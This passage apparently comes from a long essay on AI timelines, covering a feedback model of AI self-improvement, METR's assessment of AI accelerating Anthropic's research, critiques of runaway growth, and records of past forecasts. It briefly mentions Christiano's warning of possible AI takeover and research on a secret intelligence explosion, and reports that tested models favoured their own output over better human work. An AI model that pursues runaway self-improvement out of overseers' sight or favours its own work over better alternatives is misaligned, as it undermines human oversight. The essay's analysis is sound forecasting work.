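Yudkowsky calls the usual error in such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. People who list many steps tend to give each a moderate probability, which makes the product tiny. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, while ten at 90% give 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to make each estimate conditional on the earlier steps, but this is hard to do fully. In a world where researchers have found algorithms that learn faster than people, AI is probably also good at designing robots and chips, and investors have strong reasons to pay for factories. If each of the first five estimates were 80% and the last five stayed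 the same, the product of all ten would be 12%. Someone who accepts the last five estimates can't give more than 38%, even if they consider the first five steps certain.

Dependence between conditions matters just as much when each condition has its own date. If three conditions each have a 50% chance of being met by 2030, the chance of meeting all three is 12.5% if they are independent, but 50% if the same breakthrough would determine whether all three are met. A list of conditions can also leave out other routes. For example, very cheap computing might make up for poor algorithms, in which case a failure at one step would not stop the rest.

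Factories, power plants and robots don't double in number every four months. If the supply of one of them doubles every two years, a tenfold error in estimating how much the world needs moves the date by nearly seven years. An unknown threshold adds little uncertainty to the date only when the trend is fast. An automated coder needs no robots and may depend only on conditions on fast trends, but transformative AGI, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define it, also depends on slower ones. A forecaster could therefore consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and doubt that all the conditions for transformative AGI will be met by 2043.

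## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

An automated coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher matters to the date of a singularity mainly because it could develop its own successors. If AI is already speeding up this development, the process Good called an intelligence explosion may be under way. A forecaster who saw this speedup would have direct evidence that a singularity is near and a reason to raise the hazard rate for the next few years, which the passing of ten years does not provide.

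A speed-up can also level off. Compilers, search engines and faster chips all helped AI researchers work faster without setting off runaway progress. Forecasters have to ask both whether AI is speeding up AI research and whether each gain makes the next one come sooner.

### When feedback runs away

Suppose that AIs do all of a company's research and that its hardware stays the same. "Software quality" here means how much research the AIs can do on that hardware, so doubling it is like doubling the research staff. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Then:

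1. To double software quality, the AIs have to multiply the total research so far by 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
3. The AIs work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

If r is 1, this ratio is 1 and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and growth is hyperbolic. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Naam's example, in which the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, corresponds to r = 0.5.

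| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | No end |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 | 164 | No end |

The times are multiples of the time the first doubling takes. If the first doubling takes a month, a millionfold improvement (20 doublings) takes about eight months when r is 1.2 and almost 14 years when r is 0.8. But even when r is 0.8, the first thousandfold improvement takes only about two years. Feedback too weak for a runaway could therefore still change the world very quickly if the first doubling is short.

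The model assumes that twice as many AI researchers working in parallel make twice as much progress. In practice, they may duplicate work or wait for each other's results. If doubling the workforce raises research output only 1.6-fold, a runaway requires r above about 1.5. With r at 1.2, each doubling would then take about 10% longer than the last.

Nobody knows r precisely. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The range includes values below and above 1, so it leaves open whether a runaway would happen at all. They estimated a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. r should also fall eventually, because software on fixed hardware can't improve forever.

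### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a speed-up comes from a single company. Anthropic gave METR access to internal records from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published its assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the assessment.

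Anthropic scores its models, including unreleased ones, on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

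The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so the combined data may hide some of Anthropic's speed-up.

METR also used evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because AI does best on these.

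METR then asked how much of the speed-up came from AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation. METR thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no agreed estimate of AI's share.

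That 80% matters more for the singularity than the doubling itself, because a company could also double its pace by hiring, which would not be evidence of feedback. It is also the hardest part for outsiders to check. Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company told METR it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

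Anthropic's public account of its progress was more cautious than METR's, although readers might suspect the company of exaggerating because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In August it reported that AI had sped up its research, though less than twofold. Its central estimate, which it gave only in an unpublished version, was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

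A doubled pace doesn't by itself show that r is above 1. If AI gave researchers a single large boost and then stopped improving as a research tool, progress would also be faster for a while. METR thought scores from newer unreleased models made a lasting change more likely than a one-time jump, but a runaway would require the pace to keep rising. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

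### From a twofold speed-up to a date

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why making a company's models improve twice as fast requires speeding up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

AI capabilities grow because companies use more computing power and because better algorithms get more out of it. If algorithms used to provide half of the growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth. If they used to provide two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because some of the speed-up may have other causes.

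Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, labor and experiments are about equally important, so research output rises only with the square root of labor. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labor. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra thinks the labor needed now may be about ten times as much.

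In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That fits Cotra's estimate but only weakly supports it, because METR considered the polls very loose evidence and slightly different assumptions would have given Cotra an estimate of 5 or 20. People may also overrate the help they get. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median worker reported being three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

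The amount of code is an even less direct measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors add eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. Controlled experiments would provide stronger evidence, but they have become hard to run. In February, METR (2026) called the data from its newest experiment unreliable, partly because it could not measure how long developers spent on a task when they ran several AI agents at once.

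The AI Futures Project made METR's report the biggest single reason for its November update. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it historically was, which is about what one gets by attributing 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 to AI. By their reckoning, that is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They used several methods to date a Superhuman AI Researcher:

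| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
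| Davidson's toy model of a runaway in software | 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first four methods don't assume that automation will speed up progress any further. The full model does, which is partly why its date is the earliest. When the group also required its runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the dates became later. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only by assuming that software improvements can keep accelerating on their own, so it can't be evidence for that assumption.

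The group based its forecast of 2027 on these results, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, had given only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would come before 2029. The six methods give fairly similar dates, but most rely on METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic, so a mistake in that evidence would affect several of the dates at once.

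The new evidence also counts against the group's earlier model. Less than three months before, its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues admit this and look for the cause, but they call their analysis highly preliminary and reach no firm answer.

A surprise like this could also mean that the measurement is wrong. For someone who starts at 4%, METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely in a world with such a speed-up as in one without it to raise the chance to one half. If it were only five times as likely, the chance would be about 17%. The forecasters didn't have to trust their model that completely, because its probabilities leave out the chance that the model itself is wrong. Still, the public evidence, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, probably isn't strong enough to justify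 the whole change in belief. Anyone who makes that change is relying partly on METR's judgment of the evidence Anthropic removed.

Others have moved toward earlier dates. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano is warning about what could happen in that period, not giving a median date. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who interviews many AI researchers, now expects superintelligence by 2030. In June 2025, Patel had argued that AGI was not imminent because AI systems don't learn on the job as people do, and had put even odds on AI learning that well by 2032.

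Mowshowitz changed his mind less, and puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below half. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that people who changed their forecasts sharply after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. Some well-informed people had expected much less, including Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

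### A steady pace at Google

Google DeepMind found no comparable speed-up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

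Less than two months later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, to mean AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

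The two statements can both be true. If research is getting harder, a lab might need more help from AI each year to keep progressing at the same rate. AI would then be a major factor in progress without having accelerated it. Conditions may also have changed between the report and the interview. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a capability index, so it gives little reason to reject the October finding.

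Google's finding makes it harder to treat Anthropic as typical. If AI had automated research enough to start a runaway, one would expect signs of it at every leading lab with similar models. Anthropic may be ahead, it may use AI more effectively, or the two companies may measure progress differently. A second independent assessment, using the same method and with access to Google's internal models, would help decide between these explanations.

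Faster progress can also have other causes. In April, Epoch AI tested whether straight lines or accelerating curves better predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which human researchers developed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote in spring 2026 that it was too early to tell. The strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model might have come from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. METR's later work rules out that explanation for Anthropic's progress since October 2025, but not for other companies' progress.

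Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

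These are failures of research taste, the skill that the first of the AI Futures Project's methods depends on. However, Epoch AI mostly analyzes AI rather than building it as an AI company does, and public models are weaker than the ones inside the leading labs. A model with poor taste can also save researchers a lot of time by programming the experiments they choose. Hong's results are therefore consistent with METR's doubling, but they are evidence that a company won't be able to dismiss its researchers soon. In the same month, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models were improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

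### Computing power and experiments

AI systems that do research can have ideas much faster than people, but they can't test those ideas without computing power. Suppose a research project spends 30% of its time waiting for experiments to run. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take 30% of the old time, so it would be only about 3.3 times as fast. People can raise this limit by changing how they work, for example by running smaller experiments, but they can't remove it.

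In Cotra's model, research output rises with the square root of labor, so doubling the AI workforce on fixed hardware makes research only 1.4 times as fast. A runaway then requires r to be above 2 instead of 1. That threshold is probably too high, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a lab can run more experiments on the same chips.

Economists disagree about whether labor can make up for a shortage of computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labor and computing power were substitutes, so a lab with enough AI researchers could keep making progress with limited hardware. In a second model, researchers had to run experiments near the size of the largest current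 systems, which cost more each year. Labor and computing power were then complements, so adding researchers without adding chips soon achieved very little.

METR found no bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarizes this as no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. The finding is useful evidence against an immediate limit, though Anthropic removed the analysis of particular bottlenecks. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation, because a lab with enough computing power for researchers who work ten times as fast may not have enough for researchers who work a thousand times as fast.

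### Thorstad's case against a runaway

The philosopher Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would not refute him unless that rapid gain in intelligence followed.

His first premise is that this is an extraordinary claim and needs strong evidence. Sustained accelerating growth is rare, and most things that grow quickly soon slow down. This is a sound reason to start with a low probability. METR's finding is some of that evidence, but a doubled pace is much less than improvement by orders of magnitude.

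Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. But ideas can get harder to find while r stays above 1. An 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of research effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. r could be much lower for AI software than for chips, but Thorstad's premise alone doesn't rule out a runaway, because that depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

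He also expects bottlenecks, since a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part. The shortage of experiments is the clearest example in AI research. Physical limits are another obstacle. Chip factories and electricity are expensive, and transistors can't become smaller than atoms. These limits apply mainly to hardware, so they would constrain runaway improvement in software less at first. Growth must stop somewhere because of them, but that point could be far above human ability.

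His last premise, which he illustrated with transistor counts, is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Defenders can answer that a runaway requires growth in research output, regardless of how fast intelligence itself grows. The choice of scale affects this dispute, because the same models' time horizons grow exponentially while their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index grow almost linearly.

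Thorstad also responds to two philosophers who defend the hypothesis, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that this might hold for one step but not for the many steps a singularity requires. Bostrom described the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of the problem, and suggested several ways the difficulty might be low. Thorstad finds little evidence that it would be.

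Both replies are good. In the feedback model's terms, Thorstad shows that defenders had not established that r stays above 1 through many doublings, but he doesn't establish that it falls below 1. His paper appeared in 2024, before measurements like METR's existed, and those measurements still leave r unknown.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to change the world over decades, as those did. They distinguish three stages: better AI methods, products built with them, and adoption of those products. They argue that adoption limits the speed of the whole process.

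Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical example is the electric motor. Factories gained little from electricity for about forty years, until owners rearranged their buildings and reorganized their work. AI has spread faster in one sense, because anyone with an internet connection can use it. They answer that trying a tool is different from relying on it, and cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for a small percentage of working hours. The survey is now old, and models have since become able to work as agents, so the figure is a poor guide to use in 2026, though the argument about reorganizing work doesn't depend on it.

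They also argue that benchmarks exaggerate usefulness. An AI that passes the bar exam can't necessarily do a lawyer's job, because the exam tests what is easy to test. Hong's results and the gap Naam found between benchmarks and companies' internal work support this premise. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. But poor measurement can also hide progress, and a model can speed up people's work without being good at every part of it.

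Another premise is that learning about the world takes time. A medical trial has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill, and companies in risky industries have to show that a system is safe before they can rely on it. These delays are a strong objection to forecasts of sudden change in medicine or transportation, but a weaker one in AI research, where many experiments run entirely on computers. AI companies can also give a new model to their employees long before releasing it to the public, so the usual delays in adoption hardly affect the feedback loop.

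Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more papers and researchers necessarily mean faster progress, since AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglect others. Hong found that AI models tend to reuse existing ideas, which suggests that automation could make this worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence brings unlimited power. They expect AI to do little better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. This view is compatible with AI far above human level in mathematics or chess, so AI's success with a Millennium Problem doesn't refute it, though that success does show how far AI can surpass people where a computer can check the answer.

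In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined several *AI 2027* authors in a statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future, and that it might not arrive this decade. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

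The statement leaves them with a narrower disagreement than the titles suggest, and part of it is about which event counts as the singularity. If a company had a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 that quickly designed smarter-than-human minds, the singularity would have begun by Vinge's definition. But hospitals, courts and factories might still need many years to change, so it would not yet have arrived by Ulam's description, in which human affairs can no longer continue in their familiar form.

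## How past forecasts have fared and how forecast dates move

People have been predicting when machines will match human intelligence since the 1960s. Some of their dates have passed, and others have moved. When a forecaster changes a date, the predicted wait no longer falls by exactly the time that has gone by:

change in the wait = change in the predicted date − time passed

The table shows three invented forecasters who each gave a date in 2016 and again in 2026.

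| Pattern | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2026 | Wait in 2016 | Wait in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 2045 | 2045 | 29 years | 19 years |
| Receding date | 2036 | 2046 | 20 years | 20 years |
| Approaching date | 2046 | 2030 | 30 years | 4 years |

Kurzweil's dates are the clearest fixed ones. He has predicted human-level AI for 2029 since 1999 and the singularity for 2045 since 2005.

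A group's average forecast can also stay about the same for years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey first published in short form in 2014. The median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists and others, gave a median of 2050 for AGI, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The surveys asked different people different questions, so the match may be partly coincidence. If it isn't, encouraging news about AI must have offset the tendency of forecast dates to move later when years pass with little progress.

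### Dates that recede

The early predictions were too soon. The table includes two later ones for comparison.

| Forecaster | Year of prediction | Event | Predicted date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can do | By 1985 | 20 years |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | 35 years |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is largely solved | Within a generation, so about the 1990s | 25–30 years |
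| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater than human intelligence | Within thirty years, so by 2023 | 30 years |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | 24 years |

Simon and Minsky were experts who had helped found AI research. Kurzweil made his prediction 40 years after Simon made his, and the date he predicted was 44 years later than Simon's. But no one in the table postponed a prediction. Each row is a different person, and they were not all predicting the same event.

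Comparing forecasts by different people can make a predicted date seem to recede even when nobody has changed their forecast. In *How's that Singularity coming along?*, Jed Hartman (2006) noted that Vinge had written "within thirty years" in 1993 and that Kurzweil was now saying human-level AI would come within about twenty-five. The predicted wait had apparently shortened by only five years in thirteen. Hartman acknowledged that Kurzweil's date of 2029 didn't contradict Vinge's more specific claim that he would be surprised if the event came after 2030. By 2006, seventeen of Vinge's own thirty years remained.

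Hartman thought it would be interesting to check in ten years whether Kurzweil still expected 2029. Kurzweil did, and still does, so the wait has fallen from 23 years in 2006 to about three.

The best evidence of a receding date comes from larger collections of predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. In AI Impacts' edited version of the data, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. Six predictions from before 1980 were probably too early even compared with the rest.

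In the post *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong compares the pattern in AI forecasts with the stereotype of a forecaster who picks a date 20 to 30 years away, near enough for people to care about but far enough that the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check. He found that 15 to 25 years fit the data better. A commenter had guessed that the wait would be shorter than the stereotype suggests, because people seldom check predictions and a forecaster only has to give them time to forget.

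A less cynical explanation is that forecasts may come mostly from people who expect AI in about twenty years. People who think it is a century away have little reason to say so, and few people expect it next year. If this holds in each decade, the typical published forecast will stay about twenty years away even if no one ever changes their predicted date. Surveys, which also reach people who would not have volunteered a prediction, give dates about a decade later than voluntary public statements do, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as made those six early predictions. Most of his respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right, but historians of failed predictions seldom quote them.

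Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, which people have cited as proof that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the date. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction doesn't show that the experts' predictions are accurate.

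### Whether people predict AI within their own lifetimes

Some people also suspect that forecasters choose dates they can hope to live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She found that their dates closely matched the years in which they would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly later proposed that most favorable predictions about future technology fall just within the forecaster's lifetime. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

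Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, fits the rule fairly well. He will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, and he hopes that medicine will keep him alive until then. But Maes was working from a short list of well-known people, which isn't enough to establish a law.

The MIRI dataset allows a better test of whether forecasters tend to predict AI for around the end of their own lives. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted AI for that year, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, so age and predicted wait would have a correlation of −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala compared each predicted date in an earlier version of the data with the forecaster's likely lifespan, and found many dates well before the forecaster's likely death and many well after it.

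The strong form of the law, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, probably doesn't hold, although AI Impacts allows that some other effect could be masking it. A weaker form, that people tend to predict AI within their lifetimes, is hard to avoid because a wait of 15 to 25 years falls within the expected lifetime of almost anyone under 55, whatever their motives.

A forecaster who hopes to live to see the event could still be right about the date. The bias would be a reason to give the forecast less weight, but a reader would still need evidence about AI to replace that forecast with another.

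### Dates that approach faster than the calendar

In recent years many predicted dates have moved earlier. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines working without human help will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these results for the first three surveys:

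| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |

Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date hardly moved. Over the next year, which included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast wait fell by 14 years. The 2023 survey reached about four times as many people, at six conferences and journals instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that the wider sample had a notable effect on the opinions reported.

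The 2022 and 2023 surveys also both included 32 specific tasks. The forecast dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Respondents therefore changed their minds about human-level AI far more than about the tasks that would lead up to it. That looks more like a change of mood than a recalculation of when each ability will arrive, though the tasks were mostly near-term, so their dates had less room to move.

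AI has since reached one of the milestones in those forecasts. In 2023, the respondents thought it would take 27 years, until about 2050, before AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median had moved later, to about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after the second survey was conducted and about 28 years ahead of its median.

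The outcome also fits the surveys' definition of "feasible", which in 2023 meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. According to MIT Technology Review's *1万のAIエージェントがミレニアム懸賞問題を解決、人間の数学者に残る役割は？* (2026), OpenAI needed a few days, about 10,000 AI agents and several million dollars.

LEAP's panelists were closer in 2025, but they disagreed widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. AI did so in about a year. That doesn't prove either probability wrong, as it could a single predicted date, but the least optimistic quarter had thought AI more than twice as likely to fail by 2040 as to succeed.

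### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He included forecasts by superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and judged his own forecasts as harshly as the others.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
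| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
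| AI solves a Millennium problem | Todd: 7% chance by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Todd predicted higher scores than most panelists on both tests, but his predictions were still far too low. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected what they predicted for the next six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

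Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread how test scores rise. Early on, a score tends to grow by a constant factor, so if a model has gone from 2% to 4%, a later rise from 10% over a similar time is more likely to reach 20% than 12%.

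He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on total output or employment by now. Todd's revenue forecast may also turn out too high.

Other reviews found the forecasts more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were fairly close on two other tests and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which reviewed the 2016 survey after ChatGPT appeared, judged that the experts had got the overall pace of progress on the survey's 32 milestones "just right". Experts who were about right on milestones a few years away were off by nearly thirty years on the mathematics problem, so accuracy on short-range questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on every long-range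 one.

A scorecard of bold public claims looks different again. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts and counted four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
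- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The one correct prediction was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions is a very small sample, and the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing ones, which are likely to be the most extreme. It also counts every miss equally, regardless of the size of the error. AI now writes most of the code at leading companies, so Amodei's forecast was off by about a year, a much smaller error than that of the mathematics forecast.

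Todd's comparison has the opposite weakness. It covers 18 months of unusually fast progress, so a person who always predicts fast progress would score well even without any forecasting skill. Several of his measures also come from mathematics and programming, where AI has improved most.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates often and in public. Its most likely year for AGI was 2027 when it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and Kokotajlo later moved his to 2028. During 2026 the group's dates moved earlier again:

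| Time of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

In the eight months to August, Kokotajlo's predicted wait for an automated coder fell from nearly four years to 15 months. Eight months of that drop came from time passing and about two years from a change of opinion.

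Lifland's forecast changed even more abruptly in November. In August he did not expect an automated coder until January 2030, and a Superhuman AI Researcher is the next milestone after that. Less than three months later, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, he thought the AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, a shift of more than two years.

The group also graded its scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with reality and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The results varied a good deal:

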